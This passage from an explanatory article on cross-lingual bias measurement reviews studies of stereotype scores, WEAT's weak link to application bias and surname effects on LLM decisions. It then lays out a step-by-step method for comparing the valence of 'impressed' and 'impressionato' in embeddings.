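A split of five and five scores 0, seven and three scores 0.4, and ten and zero scores 1. Because the score uses the absolute value of X − 5, it measures how one-sided the choices are but not whether they follow the stereotype, so a model that always rejects the stereotype also scores 1. Random choices would average 0.246, because ten of them seldom split exactly evenly.

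The average was 0.301 for posts linked to Spain and 0.329 for those linked to Mexico. Out of ten choices, the models differed from an even split by about 1.5 for Spain and 1.6 for Mexico, compared with 1.2 for coin flips. The difference between the countries is small, but it had the same direction in all six models and for all three topics. This consistency is limited evidence because every model judged the same posts, so all six scores would rise together if the Mexican posts happened to contain more lopsided examples.

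Canada and Australia differed more, at 0.220 and 0.279. The English average combines posts from both countries, but the gap between them, 0.059, is nearly as large as the gap between the highest and lowest language averages (0.319 for German and 0.250 for English).

Sun warns against attributing any of these gaps to country or language, because the posts come from different communities and discuss different things. Content clearly affects the scores. Within English, posts with negative gender stereotypes scored 0.293 and those with positive ones 0.200, a larger gap than between any two languages.

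A low score doesn't show that a model is fair. Averaged over topics, the three commercial models scored below the level expected from random choice in 11 of 12 cases. One possible reason is that they tended to choose options by position. The audit balanced the order of the options, so a model that always chose the first one would pick the stereotype about half the time and score close to 0, even if it had learned the stereotype.

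### Why language is a poor stand-in for culture

Some languages are spoken mostly by people on one side of a dispute. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models sometimes reverse their position when the language of the prompt changes. The paper suggests that Turkish text tends to support Turkey's position in the dispute over islands in the Aegean, and Greek text Greece's. For that dispute, language is a reasonable guide to the view in the training text.

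Spanish speakers live in some twenty countries and disagree politically within each of them, so the language alone is no guide to a speaker's politics. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models political questionnaires in English, Spanish and French, sometimes telling them to answer as a supporter of one of five Argentine political groups. Qwen-2.5 showed no clear shift between languages when it had no assigned identity, but with two of the Argentine identities, its Spanish answers differed from its English ones.

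Bias tests can also carry one country's categories into another. Gamboa and colleagues describe how researchers in Sweden and South Korea merged race with ethnicity and nationality because the American category didn't fit. Tests for India needed to add caste. Of the 124 tests in their survey, only 36% explicitly documented how their makers had dealt with such cultural differences.

### Whether embedding tests predict an application's bias

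Researchers often use WEAT to decide whether an embedding is safe to build on. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether it is suitable for this purpose in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. WEAT is an intrinsic measure, meaning it is calculated from the vectors alone. Extrinsic measures are based on the errors a finished program makes and whom those errors affect.

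One of the researchers' programs worked out which person a pronoun refers to. In a sentence where a nurse treats a farmer because "she was screaming", *she* is the farmer, but a biased program might choose the nurse and get the sentence right only when the pronoun is *he*. The other programs detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The researchers compared these programs' precision (the share of flagged tweets that were hateful) and recall (the share of hateful tweets that they flagged) between target groups.

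The researchers made many versions of each embedding, some with less bias and some with more. One method removed sentences from the training text, such as those that paired women with housekeeping. Another moved chosen words closer together or further apart after training. For each version, the researchers measured the WEAT effect size, retrained the program and measured its errors. If WEAT predicted application bias, the effect size and the errors should have risen and fallen together.

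WEAT scores and performance gaps between groups mostly did not correlate. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate when using word2vec embeddings and absent when using fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT and the recall gap rose together when the researchers adjusted the finished vectors, but moved in opposite directions when they changed the training text. The Spanish experiments showed no positive correlation overall for either women or migrants.

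The Spanish experiments also had fewer data points, partly because the existing translated word lists could not be used unchanged. *Amy*, an ordinary name in the English list, sounds upper-class in Spanish. Nearly all the Spanish nouns for science and art were grammatically feminine, which can skew the test, as it did in Polish. The researchers wrote new, balanced lists, but had only one test for each kind of bias.

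### A reply with matched words

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two metrics being compared had measured different things. For example, a WEAT score for mathematics and literature has no obvious bearing on whether a program associates doctors with men. They repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of each embedding and took the WEAT words from the application's test, including its list of stereotypically male and female jobs.

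| Application | WEAT with the original lists | WEAT with matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| Working out pronouns | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, men and women | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, white and African-American English | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the words raised the correlation from almost none to very strong for pronouns, but it hardly helped with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that the pronoun task depends more on single words. Connecting *she* with *doctor* relies directly on the relationship between the two words, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

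Katô and Miyao's strong result may not hold for comparisons between languages. They changed the embeddings' bias using an expanded version of the same job and gender words that they then used in WEAT and in the application. This showed that deliberately moving those words changes both scores. But a Spanish and an English embedding ordinarily differ across the whole vocabulary, so one score could easily differ between them without the other differing in the same way.

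Studies of contextual models have also reached different conclusions about whether internal measures predict bias in applications. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) tested five language models and found that one variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in guessing people's occupations from their biographies, while other measures correlated less strongly. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined another internal measure that had seemed to predict application bias, and found that it explained only 2.5% of the variation when calculated on a different dataset from the application's own.

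### Strong associations, nearly equal decisions

Current models can strongly associate surnames with social status but hardly use that association when making decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. In one task, the models divided 100 probability points among schools or universities of different status, given only a surname. In another, they scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid, with only the surname changing in each applicant's file.

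| Model | Extra points for high status, elite against common surnames | Effect on the applicant's score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

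Gemini gave elite surnames 62 more points for high status but scored the applicants almost identically. Llama had one of the weakest associations and the largest effect on decisions, though even that was small. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but the top rows show that a strong association doesn't have to affect a decision.

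The applicants' files contained clear evidence of merit, which left little reason to rely on a surname. A surname's associations may have more influence when a file is thin or the instructions are vague. Removing the explicit scoring weights produced no reliable advantage for elite names, but the models still had the same evidence. Abdullah X had also planned to repeat part of the study in an English-language context, but the languages were never compared because the project had already spent $7.10, over its $6.75 limit for starting the extra tests.

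### What a difference in embeddings says about harm

Researchers distinguish representational harm, in which a system portrays a group unfairly, from allocative harm, in which it gives the group less of something, such as jobs, loans or reliable service. If the Spanish word for *immigrant* lies nearer to unpleasant words than the English one does, and the result holds up with other word lists and corpora, this supports the claim that immigrants appear in more unpleasant contexts in the Spanish corpus than in the English one. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues consider WEAT well suited to describing text in this way.

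A word's negative association becomes evidence of representational harm when people encounter it, for example if a writing tool suggests insulting words after *inmigrante*. Someone has to read what the tool produces to identify this harm. The score alone isn't enough, because sympathetic text can also put a word near unpleasant ones, as it may have done for dissidents on Chinese Wikipedia.

Showing allocative harm requires testing the decision itself, in the language concerned, with everything except the group held constant. The embedding result is a reason to run that test, and if the task depends on the same few words, it may also indicate the direction of the errors. The test is still worth running when the embedding score is zero. In Katô and Miyao's experiments, the pronoun program scored about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on others, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when WEAT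 found no bias.

Speakers of a language can also be at a disadvantage when its embeddings have no slant. In Levy's study, the Hebrew classifier misclassified 37% of subtitles and the English one 21%. A company that used both to find urgent complaints would serve its Hebrew-speaking customers worse, whatever their social group.

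## How to test one word in two languages, step by step

Most of the studies described so far averaged over many words, so errors in single words partly cancelled out. That doesn't happen when testing a single pair, so a researcher has to look for each error separately. The test below uses English *impressed* and Italian *impressionato* because speakers seem to feel differently about them. Thompson and colleagues call the English word unambiguously positive and the Italian one relatively more negative. The test checks whether their embeddings differ in the same way.

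### Look up how speakers rate both words

The English rating is in the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), the older set of 1,034 words that the Polish list also draws on. Two studies collected ratings for Italian translations of all these words and for 87 other words. *The adaptation of the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW) for Italian* (Montefinese, Ambrosini and colleagues, 2014) surveyed young adults. *Affective Norms for Italian Words in Older Adults* (Fairfield, Ambrosini and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 240 people with an average age of 69.

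Thompson and colleagues cite the older Italians' ratings, but ANEW's raters were young, so their example may reflect a difference in age as well as language. Fairfield and colleagues found that younger and older Italians' valence ratings correlated at 0.93, but the two groups still differed significantly on 287 of the 1,121 words, when chance would produce about 56. The younger group rated 186 of those 287 words as more pleasant than the older group did. The ratings by Montefinese and colleagues are therefore fairer to compare with ANEW's.

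Before comparing the two ratings, the researcher should standardize them, because one group may use the scale more cautiously than the other. The younger Italians' ratings averaged 5.21 with a standard deviation of 2.06, so a word they rated 4.18 would score (4.18 − 5.21)/2.06 = −0.5. Small gaps between ratings are weak evidence of a real difference, because each word in the older adults' list had only 24 raters. If their individual answers had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average could easily be off by 0.8.

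### Confirm the translation with speakers

This step guards against words with several senses, which a static embedding mixes together. *Impressionato* can describe someone who admires a performance or someone shaken by the sight of blood, and photographers use it for exposed film. *Impressed* also has an unpleasant sense in naval history, where it means forced to serve on a ship.

Bilingual speakers should translate whole sentences in both directions, because a word on its own can be ambiguous. For "I was impressed by her work", many Italians might choose *colpito*, literally "struck". The researcher should then test *colpito* too, although it can also mean hit by a bullet. If *colpito* scored as pleasant as *impressed*, the gap between *impressed* and *impressionato* would show only that dictionaries pair two words with different meanings, not that Italians write about admiration less warmly.

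Reading 100 random sentences that contain each word shows how common each sense is in the training text. If 30 of the English sentences are about sailors, the researcher can mark that sense as a separate word before training.

### Train on comparable text, more than once

The two corpora should match in genre, date and size, and the training settings should be identical. Otherwise, any difference may come from the texts or the settings rather than the languages. Subtitles translated from English may carry over English phrasing, so they should be left out.

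Grammatical gender causes another mismatch. Italian has four forms, *impressionato*, *impressionata*, *impressionati* and *impressionate*, depending on the gender and number of the people impressed. This splits the training examples among four forms, and the feminine singular appears mostly in sentences about women. Replacing the four forms with one before training, and doing the same for other Italian adjectives, removes this difference. Thompson and colleagues repeated their analysis on text with every word reduced to its dictionary form, but that would merge *impressed* with *impress*, which this test needs to keep separate.

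Rare words have unstable vectors. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that even words with 100 to 200 occurrences are often unstable. *Word Embeddings* (2020) treats each training run as a random draw from the many embeddings one algorithm can produce from one corpus. The researcher should therefore train several times in each language and compare the runs. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) describes a measure of stability, the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours that two spaces have in common. If two Italian runs share only four of the ten neighbours of *impressionato*, neither list of neighbours is a sound basis for a conclusion.

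The English word may also be much more common than the Italian one, which would make its vector more stable. To remove this advantage, you can delete random sentences that contain *impressed* until both words are equally frequent.

### List ten neighbours in each space

The researcher lists the ten nearest neighbours of each word in its own language's space, without mapping one space onto the other. Choosing neighbours only from the ANEW words and their Italian translations ensures that each one has a rating and that both lists draw on the same concepts. But the pool is small, so some of the ten may not be very close. The unrestricted lists are worth printing too, so readers can see which neighbours were left out.

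Hubs reveal little about the word under test because they are close to so many other words. With 1,034 words and ten neighbours each, an average word appears in ten lists, so one that appears in 200 is clearly a hub. *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (2019) measures the problem for a whole space by finding the smallest number of words that are the nearest neighbours of a given share of the vocabulary.

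The correction that Conneau and colleagues designed for matching words between languages also works within one language:

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(w,n) = 2\cos(w,n) - r(w) - r(n)$$

Here *r* is a word's average cosine with its *k* nearest neighbours. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) describes *k* = 10 as standard practice. Suppose *r* is 0.55 for *impressed*. A hub with a cosine of 0.62 and an *r* of 0.65 scores 1.24 − 0.55 − 0.65 = 0.04. *Delighted*, with a cosine of 0.60 and an *r* of 0.50, scores 1.20 − 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.15, so it now ranks above the hub.

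Antonyms are harder to deal with. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) points out that two words can be close because they often occur together or because they occur with the same other words. *Toronto* and *Melbourne* are close for the second reason, and so are many opposites. For example, both *impressed* and *disappointed* fit in the sentence "Critics were ___ by the film."

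Ruder and colleagues describe methods that adjust vectors using dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms. These methods would push *disappointed* away from *impressed*, but the result would depend partly on how complete the English and Italian dictionaries are. It is better to leave the vectors unadjusted and calculate the score with and without the antonyms. Choosing the antonyms can also presuppose the result, because *deluso* (disappointed) is an opposite of *impressionato* if that word expresses admiration, but another unpleasant feeling if it means shaken.

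### Score the neighbours with each language's own norms

Each neighbour's rating comes from speakers of its own language. Giving Italian neighbours the ratings of their English translations would assume that Italian and English speakers feel the same about those words, which could hide part of the difference being tested. The neighbours and ratings in this table are invented for illustration.

| Neighbour of *impressed* | Rating | Neighbour of *impressionato* | Rating |
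|---|---|---|---|
| *delighted* | 8.2 | *ammirato* (admiring) | 7.3 |
| *grateful* | 7.9 | *sorpreso* (surprised) | 6.8 |
| *proud* | 7.8 | *commosso* (moved) | 6.6 |
| *excited* | 7.8 | *stupito* (astonished) | 6.2 |
| *satisfied* | 7.7 | *incuriosito* (intrigued) | 5.8 |
| *inspired* | 7.6 | *agitato* (agitated) | 3.1 |
| *confident* | 7.6 | *turbato* (troubled) | 2.9 |
| *surprised* | 7.0 | *sconvolto* (shaken) | 2.6 |
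| *astonished* | 6.2 | *spaventato* (frightened) | 2.4 |
| *disappointed* | 2.2 | *deluso* (disappointed) | 2.3 |
| Average | 7.0 | Average | 4.6 |

These averages also need standardizing, because poor vectors mix pleasant and unpleasant words more, which pulls every word's neighbour average toward the middle of the scale. The researcher calculates a neighbour average for every rated word in the language, then subtracts the mean of those averages from the tested word's average and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the mean and standard deviation are 5.2 and 1.2 in English, and 5.2 and 1.0 in Italian. *Impressed* then scores (7.0 − 5.2)/1.2 = 1.5 and *impressionato* scores (4.6 − 5.2)/1.0 = −0.6, a gap of 2.1.

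Without *disappointed*, the English average rises to 7.53. With the same means and standard deviations, the gap becomes 2.5 if *deluso* stays in the Italian list and 2.3 if it is removed. The antonyms therefore change the size of the gap in this example but not its direction.

### Compare the gap with control words

To interpret a gap of 2.1, the researcher needs to know how large the gap is for words that speakers of both languages feel the same about. Control pairs provide that comparison, as the English-with-English baseline does for the semantic alignment score. They should be translations with nearly equal standardized human ratings, perhaps *satisfied* and *soddisfatto*, and should resemble the tested pair in frequency, part of speech and number of senses. Montefinese and colleagues' database helps with the matching because it includes word frequency, familiarity and concreteness.

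If one of 49 control pairs has a gap of at least 2.1 in either direction, the p-value is (1 + 1)/(49 + 1) = 0.04. With fewer than 19 controls, the p-value can't be as low as 0.05. If the English word in a control pair typically scores 0.5 higher than the Italian one, about 0.5 of the gap for *impressed* probably comes from the corpora or the training.

### Project both words onto a valence direction

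A second method uses all the rated words instead of ten neighbours. The researcher fits a valence direction in each language's separate space, as Sikora and colleagues did in a shared one, and measures how far each word lies along it. The researcher should leave *impressed* and *impressionato* out of the fitting so that their human ratings don't influence the result. The researcher then standardizes the projections within each language and compares the gap with the same controls.

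If both methods show a gap in the same direction, and it is larger than nearly all the control gaps, a few odd neighbours are unlikely to have caused it. Both methods use the same vectors, though, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A slanted corpus or a mixture of senses would affect both.

If the gap appears only in the neighbour scores, that suggests an antonym, a hub or a small group of related words has influenced the list. If it appears only in the projections, there are two likely explanations. *Impressionato* may be linked to unpleasant topics whose words are too far away to be among its ten neighbours, or the direction may have picked up something besides valence, such as the jargon of Wikipedia editors that appeared in Sikora's clusters. Reading sentences that contain the word can help decide between them.

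If speakers rate the words differently but neither method finds a gap, the model may have lost a difference that was in the text, or the text may never have contained one. The counts described below can help show which happened, since they don't involve a model.

### Words in pieces

The same projection works inside a language model, but the model may store *impressed* as one token and split *impressionato* into pieces such as *impression* and *ato*. *Impression* is also an English and French noun, so its starting vector may reflect usage in those languages more than in Italian.

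Adding up a word's pieces, as España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño did, gives the same cosine as averaging them, because only the length of the vector changes, but it gives a different projection. For example, two pieces that each lie 3 units along the valence direction add up to 6 but average 3. The researcher should therefore average the pieces. The researcher should also place both words in matching sentences to give the model context, and choose control words that the model splits in the same way.

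### Why a WEAT score would mislead

WEAT uses a measure that may be simpler: how much closer each word is to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and both of their reasons matter for this test.

The first concerns word frequency. In skip-gram, the dot product of two vectors reflects how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. A word *w* is therefore unbiased between a pleasant word *x* and an unpleasant word *y* if its dot products with them are equal. But WEAT uses cosines, which also divide by the lengths of the vectors:

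$$\cos(w,x) - \cos(w,y) = \frac{1}{|w|}\left(\frac{w \cdot x}{|x|} - \frac{w \cdot y}{|y|}\right)$$

A vector's length depends on how frequent its word is. Suppose both dot products are 6, and *w* has length 2, *x* has length 5 and *y* has length 4. The cosines are 0.60 and 0.75, so WEAT measures an unpleasant association that isn't in the text. The difference is zero only if *x* and *y* are equally frequent. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that gender pairs such as *man* and *woman* have roughly equal frequencies in most corpora, but that pleasant and unpleasant words may not. If the imbalance differs between English and Italian, it could by itself produce a gap between *impressed* and *impressionato*.

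Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, demonstrated the effect of word frequency by shuffling the words of English Wikipedia at random, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys its contexts. With both skip-gram and GloVe, common words still appeared associated with men, probably because *he* occurs 11.8 million times in that corpus and *she* only 3.5 million. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) cites a similar finding for WEAT, in which bias against the names of ethnic minorities correlated strongly with how often the names appeared. A researcher can shuffle the English and Italian corpora, retrain the embeddings and repeat the test, and any gap that remains comes from frequency.

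The other problem appears when each target list contains a single word. The WEAT effect size divides the difference between the two words' scores by the scores' standard deviation, which for two numbers is half that difference. The result is therefore always 2 or −2, however small the difference. *Impressed* and *impressionato* would get the maximum effect size even if their scores were 0.101 and 0.100.

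Ethayarajh and colleagues use *door* and *curtain* as their example. *Door* was the more male word when measured against *masculine* and *feminine*, but the more female one when measured against *man* and *woman*. Both effect sizes were 2, the largest possible. Both p-values were 0 because the test counted only arrangements with a strictly larger result. Two words can be arranged in only two ways, so counting ties, as permutation tests often do, would have given p-values of 0.5. This part of the criticism is much weaker for lists of 25 words.

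"Overestimates" is also a little too strong for the frequency problem, because an imbalance can hide a real association as well as create a false one. The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence statistics perfectly, which real vectors don't. It shows that WEAT can give wrong results, but not how wrong they are.

### The proposed alternative

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association (RIPA). For one pair of opposites *x* and *y*, it is

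$$\mathrm{RIPA}(w) = w \cdot \frac{x-y}{|x-y|}$$

With several pairs, the main direction that their differences share replaces the fraction. When the two dot products are equal, as in the example above, RIPA is correctly 0. Under the same assumption of perfect vectors, RIPA is proportional to log(p(w|x)/p(w|y)), which compares how often *w* appears near *x* with how often it appears near *y*.

This let the researchers compare the text with the embeddings trained on it. For 200 neutral words, the average strength of the gender association was nearly the same in the text of Wikipedia (0.125) and in the skip-gram vectors (0.119). For 68 stereotyped words, such as *nurse*, it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors. A gap between *impressed* and *impressionato* might likewise be larger in the vectors than in the corpora.

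RIPA requires paired attribute words, as *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) points out, which is a drawback for emotion because WEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words, such as *sunrise* and *filth*, aren't pairs. It also has no significance test, because whether an association is spurious depends on how often the words occurred together, which can't be determined from the vectors alone. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues considered RIPA more robust in theory than WEAT but noted that it still needed extending to more languages and kinds of bias. The projection onto a valence direction has the same form as RIPA but uses human ratings instead of pairs, and the control words provide the significance test that RIPA lacks.

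Valentini and colleagues prefer to calculate the log ratio directly from the corpus, without vectors. If *impressionato* made up 3 of every million words near pleasant words and 6 of every million near unpleasant ones, its score would be log(3/6), or about −0.69. In their shuffled text, this measure did not clearly depend on word frequency. However, it is noisy for rare words, and it misses synonyms of the listed words because it counts only words that occur near each other.

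### What to report

A published test of one word pair should give enough detail for someone else to repeat it:

- the human ratings in both languages, with the number and ages of the raters
- how speakers confirmed the translation, and which senses of each word are common in the corpora
- the source, date and size of each corpus, and how often each word occurs in it
- the training settings, the number of runs and how many neighbours the runs have in common
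- the complete neighbour lists with their ratings, and any words left out as hubs, antonyms or other forms of the same word
- the gap from each method, including any that found nothing, beside the gaps for all the control pairs
- for a language model, its exact version, the sentences used and how it splits each word

The conclusion should also name the corpora. From the invented figures, one could conclude that *impressionato* has less pleasant neighbours than *impressed* in these two corpora, by a margin that only one of 49 control pairs matched, but not that Italians are harder to impress.
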